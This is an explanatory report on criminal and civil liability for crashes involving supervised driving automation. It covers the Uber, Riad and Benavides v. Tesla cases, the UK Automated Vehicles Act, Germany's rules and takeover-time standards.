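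Publicity could instead push jurors toward blaming the driver. After the first fatal Autopilot crash, in May 2016, a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. Awad and Levine report that investigators found no evidence for it, but by then press coverage had focused on the driver.

*Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a South Korean experiment that comes closer to what happens in court. Its 6,200 participants watched animated crashes, divided the fault between the parties by percentage and set damages for pain and suffering. Some judged the cases in legal terms and others in everyday language, which tested whether thinking like a judge changes the result. The study compares human drivers with fully autonomous cars, so it can't show how jurors would treat someone who was supervising the software.

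Jurors in a real case can also find both the driver and the carmaker at fault, as they did in the Benavides case over a fatal Autopilot crash. The size of the carmaker's share of the blame then matters more to the company than whether the driver's share is larger.

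## How courts have divided blame between drivers and carmakers

A fatal crash under supervised automation can lead to a criminal case, a civil case or both. In a criminal case, prosecutors seek punishment and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, injured people or their families seek money and need only show that their claims are more likely true than not. A civil jury can also divide the blame by percentage, but a criminal jury cannot, so a driver can be guilty even if the carmaker was also at fault.

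### Degrees of carelessness

Whether a driver who stopped watching has committed a crime depends mostly on how careless they were and what they knew. US states word their laws differently, but most distinguish three degrees of fault.

| Degree of fault | Usual meaning | Example of a supervising driver |
|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | The person knew of a serious, unjustified risk and took it anyway | Keeps reading messages after several alerts to look up |
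| Gross negligence, or criminal negligence | The person missed a serious risk, and missing it fell far below ordinary care | Watches a video for minutes without thinking of the danger |
| Ordinary carelessness | The person took less care than a reasonable driver would | Looks at the navigation screen slightly too long |

Recklessness is usually enough for manslaughter, and gross negligence for a lesser homicide charge. Ordinary carelessness normally leads only to a traffic offence or a claim for damages, though in California a driver who kills someone this way can be guilty of a misdemeanour form of manslaughter. But Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Commonwealth v. Huggins* (2003) that gross negligence means the same as recklessness. The defendant had fallen asleep while speeding in a van full of children.

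Software makes it harder to prove what a driver knew. Someone who sincerely expects the car to brake may not realise how dangerous it is to look away, so prosecutors would struggle to prove recklessness, though they could still argue that the expectation was grossly negligent. A record of alerts helps prosecutors prove what the driver knew, because it shows that the car had warned the driver.

A driver who daydreams, or who sees an obstacle and waits too long for the car to avoid it, should rarely be guilty of more than ordinary carelessness. It is hard to prove that someone fell far below ordinary care if many careful people would have done the same.

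Courts can convict distracted drivers in cases that don't involve automation. CBS News' *Man convicted of negligent manslaughter in fatal Harford County school bus crash* describes a Maryland man who used Instagram, Chess.com and another app while driving, until 38 seconds before he hit a car that was waiting to turn. He covered 371 feet in the last five seconds without braking. The impact pushed the car into the path of a school bus, and a 16-year-old passenger died. In 2026 a court convicted him of criminally negligent manslaughter, which carries at most three years in prison. The state's attorney said such cases "can be extremely challenging to prosecute". A Level 2 driver who did the same could cite the software as a reason for feeling safe, but would have disobeyed an explicit instruction to watch the road.

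### The people prosecutors have charged

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to supervise the car, was in the driver's seat. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, but the software did not register a need to brake hard until 1.3 seconds before. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the software was driving and had not designed the system to alert the operator.

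Tempe's police chief at first suggested that the crash would have been hard to avoid. Her department later called it "entirely avoidable" and found that Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show and that she had looked down 166 times, for nearly 7 of the last 22 minutes. Her last look down lasted 5.3 seconds and ended half a second before the impact. Police calculated that if Vasquez had braked just over half a second sooner, Herzberg would have had time to get clear. Vasquez said she had been monitoring the car's central console.

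In 2019 a county attorney found no basis for criminal liability against Uber, and the following year prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation. In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of death or injury, and it doesn't require proof that the defendant caused a death. The plea fit the clearest evidence, which was that she wasn't watching. It didn't settle how much blame Uber deserved for disabling the brakes and for cutting its test crews from two people to one, a change that had worried some employees.

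On December 29, 2019, Kevin Riad's Tesla Model S left a freeway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people in it. A Tesla engineer testified that sensors had detected a hand on the wheel, but the car's data showed no braking in the six minutes before the crash. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. It was probably the first US felony case against a driver using a widely sold Level 2 system. He pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023.

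Because neither case went to trial, no jury decided whether relying on the software made these lapses more or less excusable. No appeals court ruled on whether difficulty staying attentive can be a defence.

The Philadelphia BlueCruise prosecution could address part of this. Fox 29's *Woman charged with DUI for deadly I-95 crash in March* lists charges that include homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence, homicide by vehicle, involuntary manslaughter and reckless driving. The driver's lawyer pointed out that the first charge requires proof that intoxication caused the deaths, according to IMPO's *Philadelphia Woman Driving Partially Automated Mustang Mach-E Charged After Deadly Crash*. The defence could therefore argue that the car's failure to brake caused them instead. That argument looks difficult to make, because a crash can have several causes and the NTSB put her impairment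 first in its account of this one. It would be much stronger if a sober driver would also have hit the stopped cars.

On June 19, 2026, a delivery driver's Tesla Model 3 left a residential street near Katy, Texas, and crashed through the front of a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told deputies that he had been using Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. According to Covering Katy News' *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash*, the NTSB's preliminary report found that he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down and that the car was traveling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

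Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on July 1. In Texas they must prove recklessness, so it matters why he pressed the pedal. He told medical staff that he had put the car in self-driving mode and then "passed out". Covering Katy News' *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home* reported that tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or common street drugs. Engadget's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman* reported that investigators also found searches on his phone such as "tesla fsd too timid". The searches suggest he wanted the car to drive more assertively, but they are weak evidence that he chose to accelerate to 70 mph towards a house. Pressing the wrong pedal by mistake would not normally be reckless.

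If the data are right, the driver was controlling the car's speed himself, so the case has little bearing on people who fail to catch the software's errors. News reports up to early December 2026 mention no plea, trial or verdict in either Katy or Philadelphia.

### Why companies have escaped criminal charges

In all four cases, prosecutors charged the driver and not the company. This resembles the pattern Elish warned about, in which the nearest person takes the blame. But three of the four drivers allegedly did something much worse than daydream: one streamed a show, one drove drunk and one floored the accelerator. The cases are therefore poor evidence that prosecutors pursue blameless drivers, and better evidence that they seldom pursue the company when the driver has clearly done wrong.

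A driver is also easier to convict than a company. Homicide laws fit cases where one person does something dangerous, but many people take part in a company's decisions about monitoring or braking. To convict the company, prosecutors usually have to show that particular employees or managers had a guilty state of mind and that the company should be held responsible for it.

Criminal law doesn't rule out prosecuting a carmaker over a death. Indiana tried Ford for reckless homicide after three young women died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, and a jury acquitted the company in 1980. The closest case in automated driving involved a driverless Cruise taxi, which in 2023 dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. Cruise admitted the next year to giving federal regulators a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for the report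 rather than for the injury.

### What an injured person must prove

A person injured by a supervised car can sue the driver, the carmaker or both. The claim against the driver is usually for negligence, which means that the driver caused the injury by taking less care than a reasonable person would. Because drivers have a duty to watch the road, these claims are fairly simple when the driver was on the phone.

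Claims against the carmaker usually concern the design or the warnings. In the Benavides case, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out two tests for a defective design in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The risk-utility test requires proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

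The consumer-expectation test also covers foreseeable misuse. If a carmaker could have predicted that drivers would ignore the manual, it can't defend a design just by pointing out that a driver did. Evidence from attention research that people stop watching reliable software may partly excuse a driver, and it also makes the lapse easier for the company to foresee.

Florida law doesn't require a manufacturer to sell the safest possible product, prevent every accident or warn about obvious dangers. If the user never read a warning, its wording generally can't have caused the injury, unless the manufacturer's own failing stopped the user from reading it.

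Comparative fault rules divide damages among parties by their share of the blame. Suppose a driver suffers $1 million in losses, and a jury puts 67% of the blame on the driver and 33% on the carmaker. Under California's rule, the carmaker would owe the driver $330,000. In most states the driver would get nothing, because the law bars claims by people who bear most of the blame.

Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. In those cases, a jury could find the software defective and Tesla could still owe the driver's family nothing because the driver was also at fault. An injured bystander who did nothing wrong doesn't face that obstacle.

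### The crash in Key Largo

On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot capped its own speed at 45 mph on the unlit two-lane road, but McGee used the accelerator to reach 62 mph. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator.

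The driver dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

McGee told police, "I dropped my phone and looked down and I ran the stop sign". He agreed that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds at the speed he was driving.

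The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert. Drivers typically need longer than that to take over, and McGee was reaching towards the floor.

### Each side's theory

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He had overridden the speed limit that Autopilot set, and he admitted knowing that the car could not drive itself and that stopping at signs was his job. Tesla also argued that no car sold in 2019 could have braked for the side of a parked vehicle at that speed in the dark. It pointed out that people drop phones in ordinary cars too, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

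The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides's estate, accepted that McGee had been careless but argued that Tesla's design had encouraged his carelessness. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for highways and other limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere. General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system to suitable roads, and the NTSB had recommended such limits in 2017.

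The strongest evidence about monitoring came from McGee's car. In three months, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He had learned to regain access by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had already received one lockout and five audible warnings, and one more warning would have locked him out again. Tesla had a record of this misuse but did not train him or significantly restrict his access. Alan Moore, one of the plaintiffs' experts, proposed disabling Autosteer for a week after three lockouts.

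Those lockouts also count against McGee, because the car had repeatedly warned him that he wasn't paying attention. They support the claim that he knew better as well as the claim that Tesla knew the warnings weren't changing his behavior.

The plaintiffs' weakest point was causation. Their other main expert, Mary Cummings, thought McGee had become complacent, but conceded that she could only speculate about whether he would have used his phone without Autopilot. Judge Beth Bloom ruled that the plaintiffs didn't have to prove with certainty that he wouldn't have in order to get a trial. Under Florida law, an injury can have several causes, and a carmaker can be liable without being the main one.

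Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn McGee, because everyone knows that driving without looking is dangerous. Bloom thought the jury had to consider instead whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious. McGee had testified that he thought of the system as a "copilot" that would "avoid crashes". Bloom compared him to a ship's captain who knows that he is responsible for the voyage but believes that his first mate can steer safely.

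She also cited Tesla's publicity, including Musk's claims that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. Some of the evidence that customers were confused is weak. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. McGee didn't think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase.

Fortune (2025) reported before the trial that Judge Bloom had dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. She let a jury decide the claims about the design and the warnings, and whether Tesla should pay punitive damages.

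### How a $329 million verdict left Tesla owing $243 million

On August 1, 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The plaintiffs had asked for $345 million. Law360 put the whole verdict at $329 million, with $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The table shows what Tesla has to pay. The payments to each plaintiff come from Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Dividing those payments by 0.33 gives the full losses.

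| | Full loss | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | about $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | about $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total compensation | about $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| **Total owed by Tesla** | | **$242.6 million** |

Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share of the damages. McGee's 67% came to about $86 million, and he had already settled separately with the plaintiffs. If his settlement was for less than that, they can't collect the difference from Tesla.

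Punitive damages punish a company for its own conduct, so the jury's division of blame doesn't reduce them. Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes. Before the trial, Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). Without the punitive damages, refusing would have saved Tesla about $17 million before legal costs.

The jury had no formula for the 67% and 33%, and another jury could have chosen different figures, but the split is easy to understand. The plaintiffs' own expert agreed that McGee was in a better position than Tesla to prevent the crash in the last five seconds. But Tesla had months to respond to his lockouts and years to decide where Autopilot would work. The result doesn't support Awad and Levine's prediction that juries would be too lenient with carmakers, though one verdict is limited evidence.

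### Do carmakers insure against reckless drivers?

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". In February 2026 she refused, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

The jury made Tesla pay a third of the loss because of Tesla's own choices about roads, monitoring and warnings, and left the larger share with McGee. The verdict doesn't depend on a rule that companies must pay whenever someone misuses their products. Tesla is right that they shouldn't have to, and Bloom's own order had said much the same about Florida law. Under such a rule, careful customers would bear the cost through higher prices. Tesla's argument would be a better defence if nobody could have foreseen the misuse, but Tesla had recorded McGee misusing its product 23 times.

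Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where several groups have supported it. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to the $200 million in punitive damages because the jury held the driver mainly responsible. But a company with a minor share of the blame for a crash may still have behaved recklessly. Whether Tesla did is open to dispute, since it gave many warnings and regulators had not required it to restrict Autopilot to certain roads.

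The amount of punitive damages may be easier to challenge. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensation. If the court applies the cap to the $42.6 million in compensation that Tesla owes, punitive damages would be limited to about $128 million, reducing the total to about $170 million. If it uses the full $129 million in compensation, the cap would be $387 million and the award would stand.

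The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, warns that the verdict would give carmakers a duty to adopt features that are not industry standard. That worry is reasonable for Moore's proposed week-long ban, but it applies less to limits on where the software can run, since General Motors already had such limits. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to build safer products, as Curley reported in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026).

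Benavides's estate and Angulo told the court in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). In November, Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reported Tesla's argument that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car. The appeal was pending in early December 2026. The jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, but a reasoned decision on appeal would influence them.

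### The trials Tesla won

Tesla had won two earlier trials in California, both in 2023. In the Los Angeles trial, a woman claimed that Autopilot had steered her Model S into the median of a city street. Tesla replied that its manual told drivers not to use Autopilot on city streets, and the jury rejected her claim. In Benavides, the plaintiffs used a similar warning against Tesla, asking why the car let drivers do something the manual told them not to do.

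The other trial, in Riverside, concerned a 2019 crash in which Micah Lee's Model 3 veered off a freeway, hit a tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy, sued Tesla for $400 million. They argued that a manufacturing defect had made Autopilot turn the wheel sharply (Nayak, 2023, *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn't at fault in first lawsuit*). Tesla answered that Lee had been drinking, that only a person could have turned the wheel so far, and that nobody had shown Autopilot was on. The jury sided with Tesla on its fourth day of deliberation.

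The evidence differed between the two cases. In Riverside, the two sides disputed whether the software had been driving at all. In Miami, they agreed that Autopilot had been on to some degree, and the car's data showed what the car had detected. The victims' innocence can't explain the different outcomes, since Lee's passengers were no more to blame than Benavides was.

The legal theory probably mattered as much. Both California plaintiffs said that the software had done something wrong, so they had to prove a malfunction, and Tesla could win by showing that human error caused the crash. The Miami plaintiffs objected to Autopilot's design, so they could win even if it had worked as Tesla intended. McGee's inattention became part of their case because they argued that the design should have guarded against such lapses. This approach suits crashes in which the driver stopped watching. It would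 help less if the driver was watching when the car suddenly swerved, because that driver would still have to show that the software was at fault.

### Cases that end in settlements

Most suits of this kind never reach a jury. In June 2026 Tesla settled a case over a pedestrian killed by one of its cars in Arizona in 2023 (Chen, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Fatal Pedestrian Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026). That case could have tested who is responsible for a crash when a driver is using Full Self-Driving (FSD), which drives on far more kinds of road than the Autopilot in McGee's car.

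In September Tesla settled another lawsuit, over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez. In 2023 his Model S hit a fire truck at 70 mph on a California freeway, after Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes. His family said Tesla's publicity had led him to trust Autopilot too much, and Tesla said he had ignored its warnings. The judge had ruled that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading" and that the case could go to a jury, which means only that the family might be able to prove its claim. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that the settlement terms are confidential.

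Settlements give families money sooner and without the risk of losing at trial. But they produce no finding about who was at fault, set no precedent, and often keep the amount secret. They also make trial results unrepresentative, because a company has most reason to settle the cases it expects to lose. Tesla's two wins therefore can't show how it would have done in the cases it settled, and Benavides, where it turned down a settlement, may not be typical either. Tesla was ordered to pay four times what the plaintiffs in Benavides had offered to accept, which gives it more reason to settle the next strong case against it.

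The lawsuit over the Katy crash may be another test. Avila's family has sued both the driver and Tesla, alleging negligence, a defective design and inadequate warnings, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Katy Tesla crash* (2026). In the suit, the family suggests that the car may have accelerated by itself, but the accelerator pedal data seem to contradict this. If those data hold up, the driver pressed the pedal to the floor, and a jury may find it hard to blame Tesla's software. The family will then have a harder case than the Benavides plaintiffs did, because McGee was pressing the pedal lightly enough for Autopilot to keep steering, and he expected it to protect him.

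## Laws that move responsibility from the driver to the company

The jury in the Key Largo case divided the blame more than six years after the crash. Legislatures can decide part of this in advance by specifying who is responsible for the driving while the software is on. Britain has gone furthest. Its *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* frees the person in the driver's seat from criminal responsibility for how a self-driving car drives, until a defined moment when that responsibility returns. The protection does not cover people who supervise Level 2 software.

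### The British procedure

A car first needs authorisation from the Secretary of State for Transport. To get it, the car must be able to travel "autonomously", safely and legally in at least some places and conditions. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or the road to intervene immediately. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) can't meet that definition however well it drives, because Tesla relies on the driver to monitor it.

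Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally a company, with general responsibility for keeping the car fit to drive itself. The government's December 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, says this company will need enough money to update the software throughout the car's life and to pay any penalties. If the car breaks a traffic law, the Secretary of State can suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

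When the driver switches the feature on, they become the user-in-charge. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), then protects them from prosecution for offences arising from how the car drives, ranging from speeding to causing death by dangerous driving.

The car can issue a transition demand, the British term for a takeover request, which starts a transition period. The car must keep driving safely and legally until the period ends, and then signal that it has ended. If the person hasn't taken over by then, the car must respond safely, but the person's immunity has normally ended.

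| When the offence happens | Position of the person in the seat |
|---|---|
| The car is driving and has made no demand | Immune |
| During the transition period, before the person takes over | Immune |
| Just after the person takes over | Immune if the car caused the problem and the person then drove as a careful and competent driver would |
| After the period has ended, with no takeover | Responsible as the driver, unless the car failed to deal safely with the missed takeover |

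Oddly, under the rule in the third row, someone who grabs the wheel two seconds after the demand can be judged on their driving, while someone who sits still for the whole period keeps full immunity. Few people would think about this with a lorry in front of them, and most would act to save themselves. Unless courts are generous about what a careful driver could do two seconds after looking up from a screen, the law will penalise people for trying to prevent a crash.

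A person who claims immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. The best evidence will be in the car's data. The Act lets ministers require companies to collect data and share it with public authorities and insurers, but the section on sharing doesn't mention the accused driver. If a British car's records of its demands were as patchy as the Ford's sensor data in San Antonio, an innocent person could struggle to prove when the transition period had started.

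### What the user-in-charge still has to do

The user-in-charge must stay awake and in the driving seat, hold a licence, and be sober enough to drive. They don't have to watch the road. The government expects them to be able to use the car's built-in screen, which will switch itself off when the car issues a demand, but using a mobile phone remains illegal.

They also keep the duties unrelated to steering or braking, such as insuring the car, making sure children wear seat belts, paying tolls and parking legally. The Act creates a new offence of using an automated car in a dangerous condition if a careful user would have seen the danger when switching the feature on. If someone dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. A user who tampers with the car so that it drives itself outside its authorised places or conditions loses the immunity.

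This division fits accounts in which blame depends on control, because the person is responsible for what they can check or choose and the company for the driving.

### How safe the car must be

The Act requires the government to write a statement of safety principles that aims for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall. In the draft set out in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport chose "equivalent to" that standard instead of a higher one. The department reasons that careful and competent drivers are safer than average ones, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It also argues that nobody has defined a higher standard that regulators could measure, and that requiring one would delay cars that could save lives.

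In an earlier consultation on the same standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% were against. Some wanted it to be more ambitious. The draft doesn't cover the handover from car to person, which the department has left to other rules, so the published standard won't show whether a transition period is long enough.

### Names, advertisements and the start date

The Act also restricts marketing. According to the law firm Weightmans, section 79 makes it an offence to publish commercial communications likely to confuse people into thinking that an unauthorised car can travel autonomously. The government has suggested reserving terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for authorised cars. If it does, Tesla could not call a supervised system "Full Self-Driving", even with "(Supervised)" added to the name.

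The protection for private users doesn't apply yet. Ministers can't authorise any car until Parliament has approved the safety statement. In autumn 2026, the technology trade association techUK reported in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the department was still analysing responses and would consult on the remaining rules around the turn of the year. The official *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* gives 2027 as the target, and the law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of that year.

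### Whom the British line leaves out

The Act grew out of a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, official bodies that recommend changes to the law. In their joint report of January 2022, the commissions cited research showing that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to take part in it. They concluded that the law "should not make unrealistic demands of humans".

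That is a good reason to let people look away from a car that can drive itself, and to worry about Level 2 drivers, who have exactly the task the research describes and get no protection. The commissions wanted a clear line because, in their view, people either pay attention or they don't, and a driver allowed to look away can't be blamed for missing something.

On a practical level, the commissions also expected that some people would stop watching software that still needs supervision if the law excused those supervising it. They wanted carmakers to gain a commercial advantage by building cars that are safe without a human monitor. Both reasons justify keeping a duty to watch in Level 2 cars, but neither shows that a driver who tried to watch and failed deserves punishment.

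### Germany's duty to stay ready

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), in 2017. Under the amendment, someone who switches on a Level 3 system is still legally the driver, even though they aren't steering. They may turn away from the traffic and the controls, but must stay *wahrnehmungsbereit* (ready to perceive). They must take over without delay when the car signals them to, or when they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

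The German government's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021) explains that "without delay" means without culpable hesitation, which courts must judge case by case. Unlike a fixed time limit, this standard lets courts take account of a difficult scene or a confusing alarm, but drivers won't know until afterwards whether they were quick enough. The report adds that turning away while using a mere assistance system can still count as negligence, so Level 2 drivers can still be responsible under German law, as they are under British law.

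The duty to notice "obvious circumstances" is harder to defend. Examples given when the upper house of Germany's parliament debated the amendment included important road signs and bad weather. The two British law commissions objected that someone who isn't concentrating is unlikely to notice a sign, let alone that the car has ignored it. They had similar doubts about French rules that expect Level 3 users to respond to emergency vehicles, since a user may be deaf or listening to loud music. They warned that such duties could let companies blame people for software failures, which is also Elish's concern.

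Some events, such as a fire inside the car, are obvious even to a person who is reading. The commissions accept that a user-in-charge should respond to such events, but they don't count the response as driving. German courts could avoid most of the difficulty by interpreting "obvious" just as narrowly.

### Is ten seconds enough?

UN Regulation 157, a technical standard for approving systems that keep a car in its lane, requires the car to give the person at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request. If they don't respond, the car must stop safely. The British government calls this a de facto international benchmark, but its own Act sets no minimum time, and the government has asked whether it should.

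Ten seconds is longer than the average first response of 2.72 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' review, but shorter than the 25.7 seconds that Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver took when nothing was urgent. A literature review for the British government found some support for ten seconds but no single accepted takeover time. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the law commissions that the period should depend on what people are allowed to do in the car, since watching a film may absorb them more than eating a sandwich.

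The regulation at first covered speeds up to 60 km/h, at which a car travels 167 metres in ten seconds. Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h, and the change took effect in 2023. At 130 km/h, a car that doesn't slow down travels 361 metres in ten seconds, so it has to recognise most problems much earlier or brake while it waits for the person to take over.

A handover period that is too short for some people matters much more for blame than for safety, because the car should stop if they are slow to take over. In Britain, a user who needs 12 seconds could become criminally responsible after ten, even though their conduct did not change at that moment. Protecting users whose cars fail to stop safely removes the worst cases, but the commissions would accept, as a minimum, a controlled stop in the traffic lane with hazard lights flashing. The crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia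 show how dangerous a stopped car in a live lane can be.

A broader UN regulation on automated driving would set no minimum notice period and would leave manufacturers to justify their choice in a safety case. In June 2026 the British government expected it to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopted it. A flexible period makes engineering sense, because a motorway and a car park need different amounts of notice. But it also lets the manufacturer help choose when blame passes to its customer after its software reaches its limits. Regulators would need to check that the period is long enough for slower users and for people doing anything the car allows them to do.

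### China and the United States

In February 2026, China's Supreme People's Court published a guiding case, which lower courts are expected to follow, about a drunk man who had switched on his car's driver-assistance system and used a device to fool its monitoring. The court held that a person who activates such a system is still driving and remains responsible for safety. That principle applies to anyone who uses the system, but the man's conduct was so bad that almost any theory of blame would reach the same result. The case therefore gives little guidance about a sober driver who was watching and reacted too late.

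US states also treat the person supervising a Level 2 car as its driver. The states' newer laws mostly concern cars that can do all of the driving. Florida treats an automated driving system as the operator while it is on, even if a person is in the car. A 2017 Texas law instead makes the system's owner the operator under traffic law. The owner is usually a company if the car belongs to a taxi fleet, but could be the customer if the car is private. Declaring that a human isn't driving therefore doesn't necessarily make the manufacturer responsible.

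Two bills pending in Congress would change companies' obligations. The SELF DRIVE bill would require makers of automated driving systems to prepare a safety case, and would limit states' power to set their own rules. The Stay in Your Lane bill would make manufacturers define where their systems can drive safely and keep them from operating elsewhere. A limit like this on Level 2 cars would address the main complaint in Benavides, that Tesla let drivers use Autosteer on roads it wasn't meant for. It wouldn't determine who is to blame when the software fails on a suitable road.

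### Companies that promise to pay

A carmaker can also accept responsibility before a law requires it. Mercedes-Benz said in 2022 that it would take responsibility for crashes while Drive Pilot was driving, as long as the owner used it properly. In July 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses in China when its automated parking caused an accident, so that owners wouldn't have to claim on their own insurance.

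These promises are evidence of what companies believe about their software. BYD's offer covered parking, where speeds are low and a mistake usually damages only a bumper. Mercedes-Benz's promise covered a system limited to slow traffic on selected highways. Neither company was relying on drivers to catch errors at full speed on any road.

A company's promise to pay the damages a driver owes is more limited than a statute. The company sets the conditions and can withdraw the offer for future customers. The promise also can't protect the driver from prosecution or prison, so that protection has to come from the law.

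### Why carmakers have held back from Level 3

Several companies are withdrawing Level 3 even as driving software improves, which suggests that accepting liability depends on more than confidence in the software. S&P Global listed liability among the reasons for the withdrawals, but it is hard to tell how much it matters.

A May 2026 paper by the German parliament's research service, also titled *Autonomes Fahren*, attributes the withdrawals by Mercedes-Benz and BMW to high costs and low demand. According to the studies and companies it reviews, the biggest obstacle is the lack of internationally harmonised rules, because a carmaker can't recover its costs by selling such a system in Germany alone. The paper also names unresolved questions about how insurers and manufacturers should share responsibility as a major challenge.

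German law makes a vehicle's keeper liable without fault, so insurers pay victims first and may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Manufacturers therefore don't face every victim directly, yet Mercedes-Benz and BMW still dropped Level 3, which suggests that liability wasn't the only reason. Companies may also prefer to cite weak demand in public rather than doubts about their own software. Internal estimates of liability costs per car would be better evidence of how much liability mattered than press statements are, but no carmaker has an incentive to publish them.

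The British and German rules protect people who are allowed to look away from the road while the car drives, but carmakers mostly sell cars whose drivers must keep watching. A company that calls its system Level 2 avoids the cost of making it safe without a human monitor and keeps the customer legally responsible for watching.

### Tying the duty to what people can do

In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023), William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman propose treating the software in these cars as a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human one. If the software drove in a way that would be negligent for a person, the manufacturer would be liable, and the victim wouldn't have to prove a defect in the code.

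The human supervisor could still share the blame, but only for failing to do something people can realistically do. The manufacturer would therefore need monitoring that keeps drivers attentive, and the driver would need enough time to react. Widen and Koopman would give the person at least ten seconds free of blame after a car that had been driving itself asks them to take over, and longer if the situation required it.

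Under this rule, a driver who was watching the road would not be liable for negligence if the car swerved and hit a cyclist half a second later. A driver who kept reading messages after several alerts would still be at fault. The San Antonio crash would probably fall between these two cases, because the driver had time to see the Honda, but Ford's monitor had recorded him as attentive while he looked mostly at a screen.

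A jury applying comparative fault can already weigh all of this. Widen and Koopman's rule would make the outcome more predictable, stop a company from relying on a warning in the manual that no ordinary person could have followed, and spare victims an expensive argument about how a neural network works.

The proposal is less clear about a driver who watches the road but waits too long because they expect the car to brake. To decide what people can realistically do, courts would need evidence about what drivers expect the car to do as well as how quickly they react. Victor and colleagues' test-track results provide some of this evidence, but they come from one car and two obstacles.

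### What it would cost to shift the blame

The most serious objection is that drivers who expect the company to pay will watch the road less, and some probably would. Fear of prosecution can stop drivers from using their phones, and the law should preserve that effect, as Widen and Koopman's rule does. But fear can do much less to prevent lapses in attention that drivers can't avoid by trying harder. Moving liability also gives the manufacturer a stronger reason to improve driver monitoring and limit where the software works, neither of which a driver can do.

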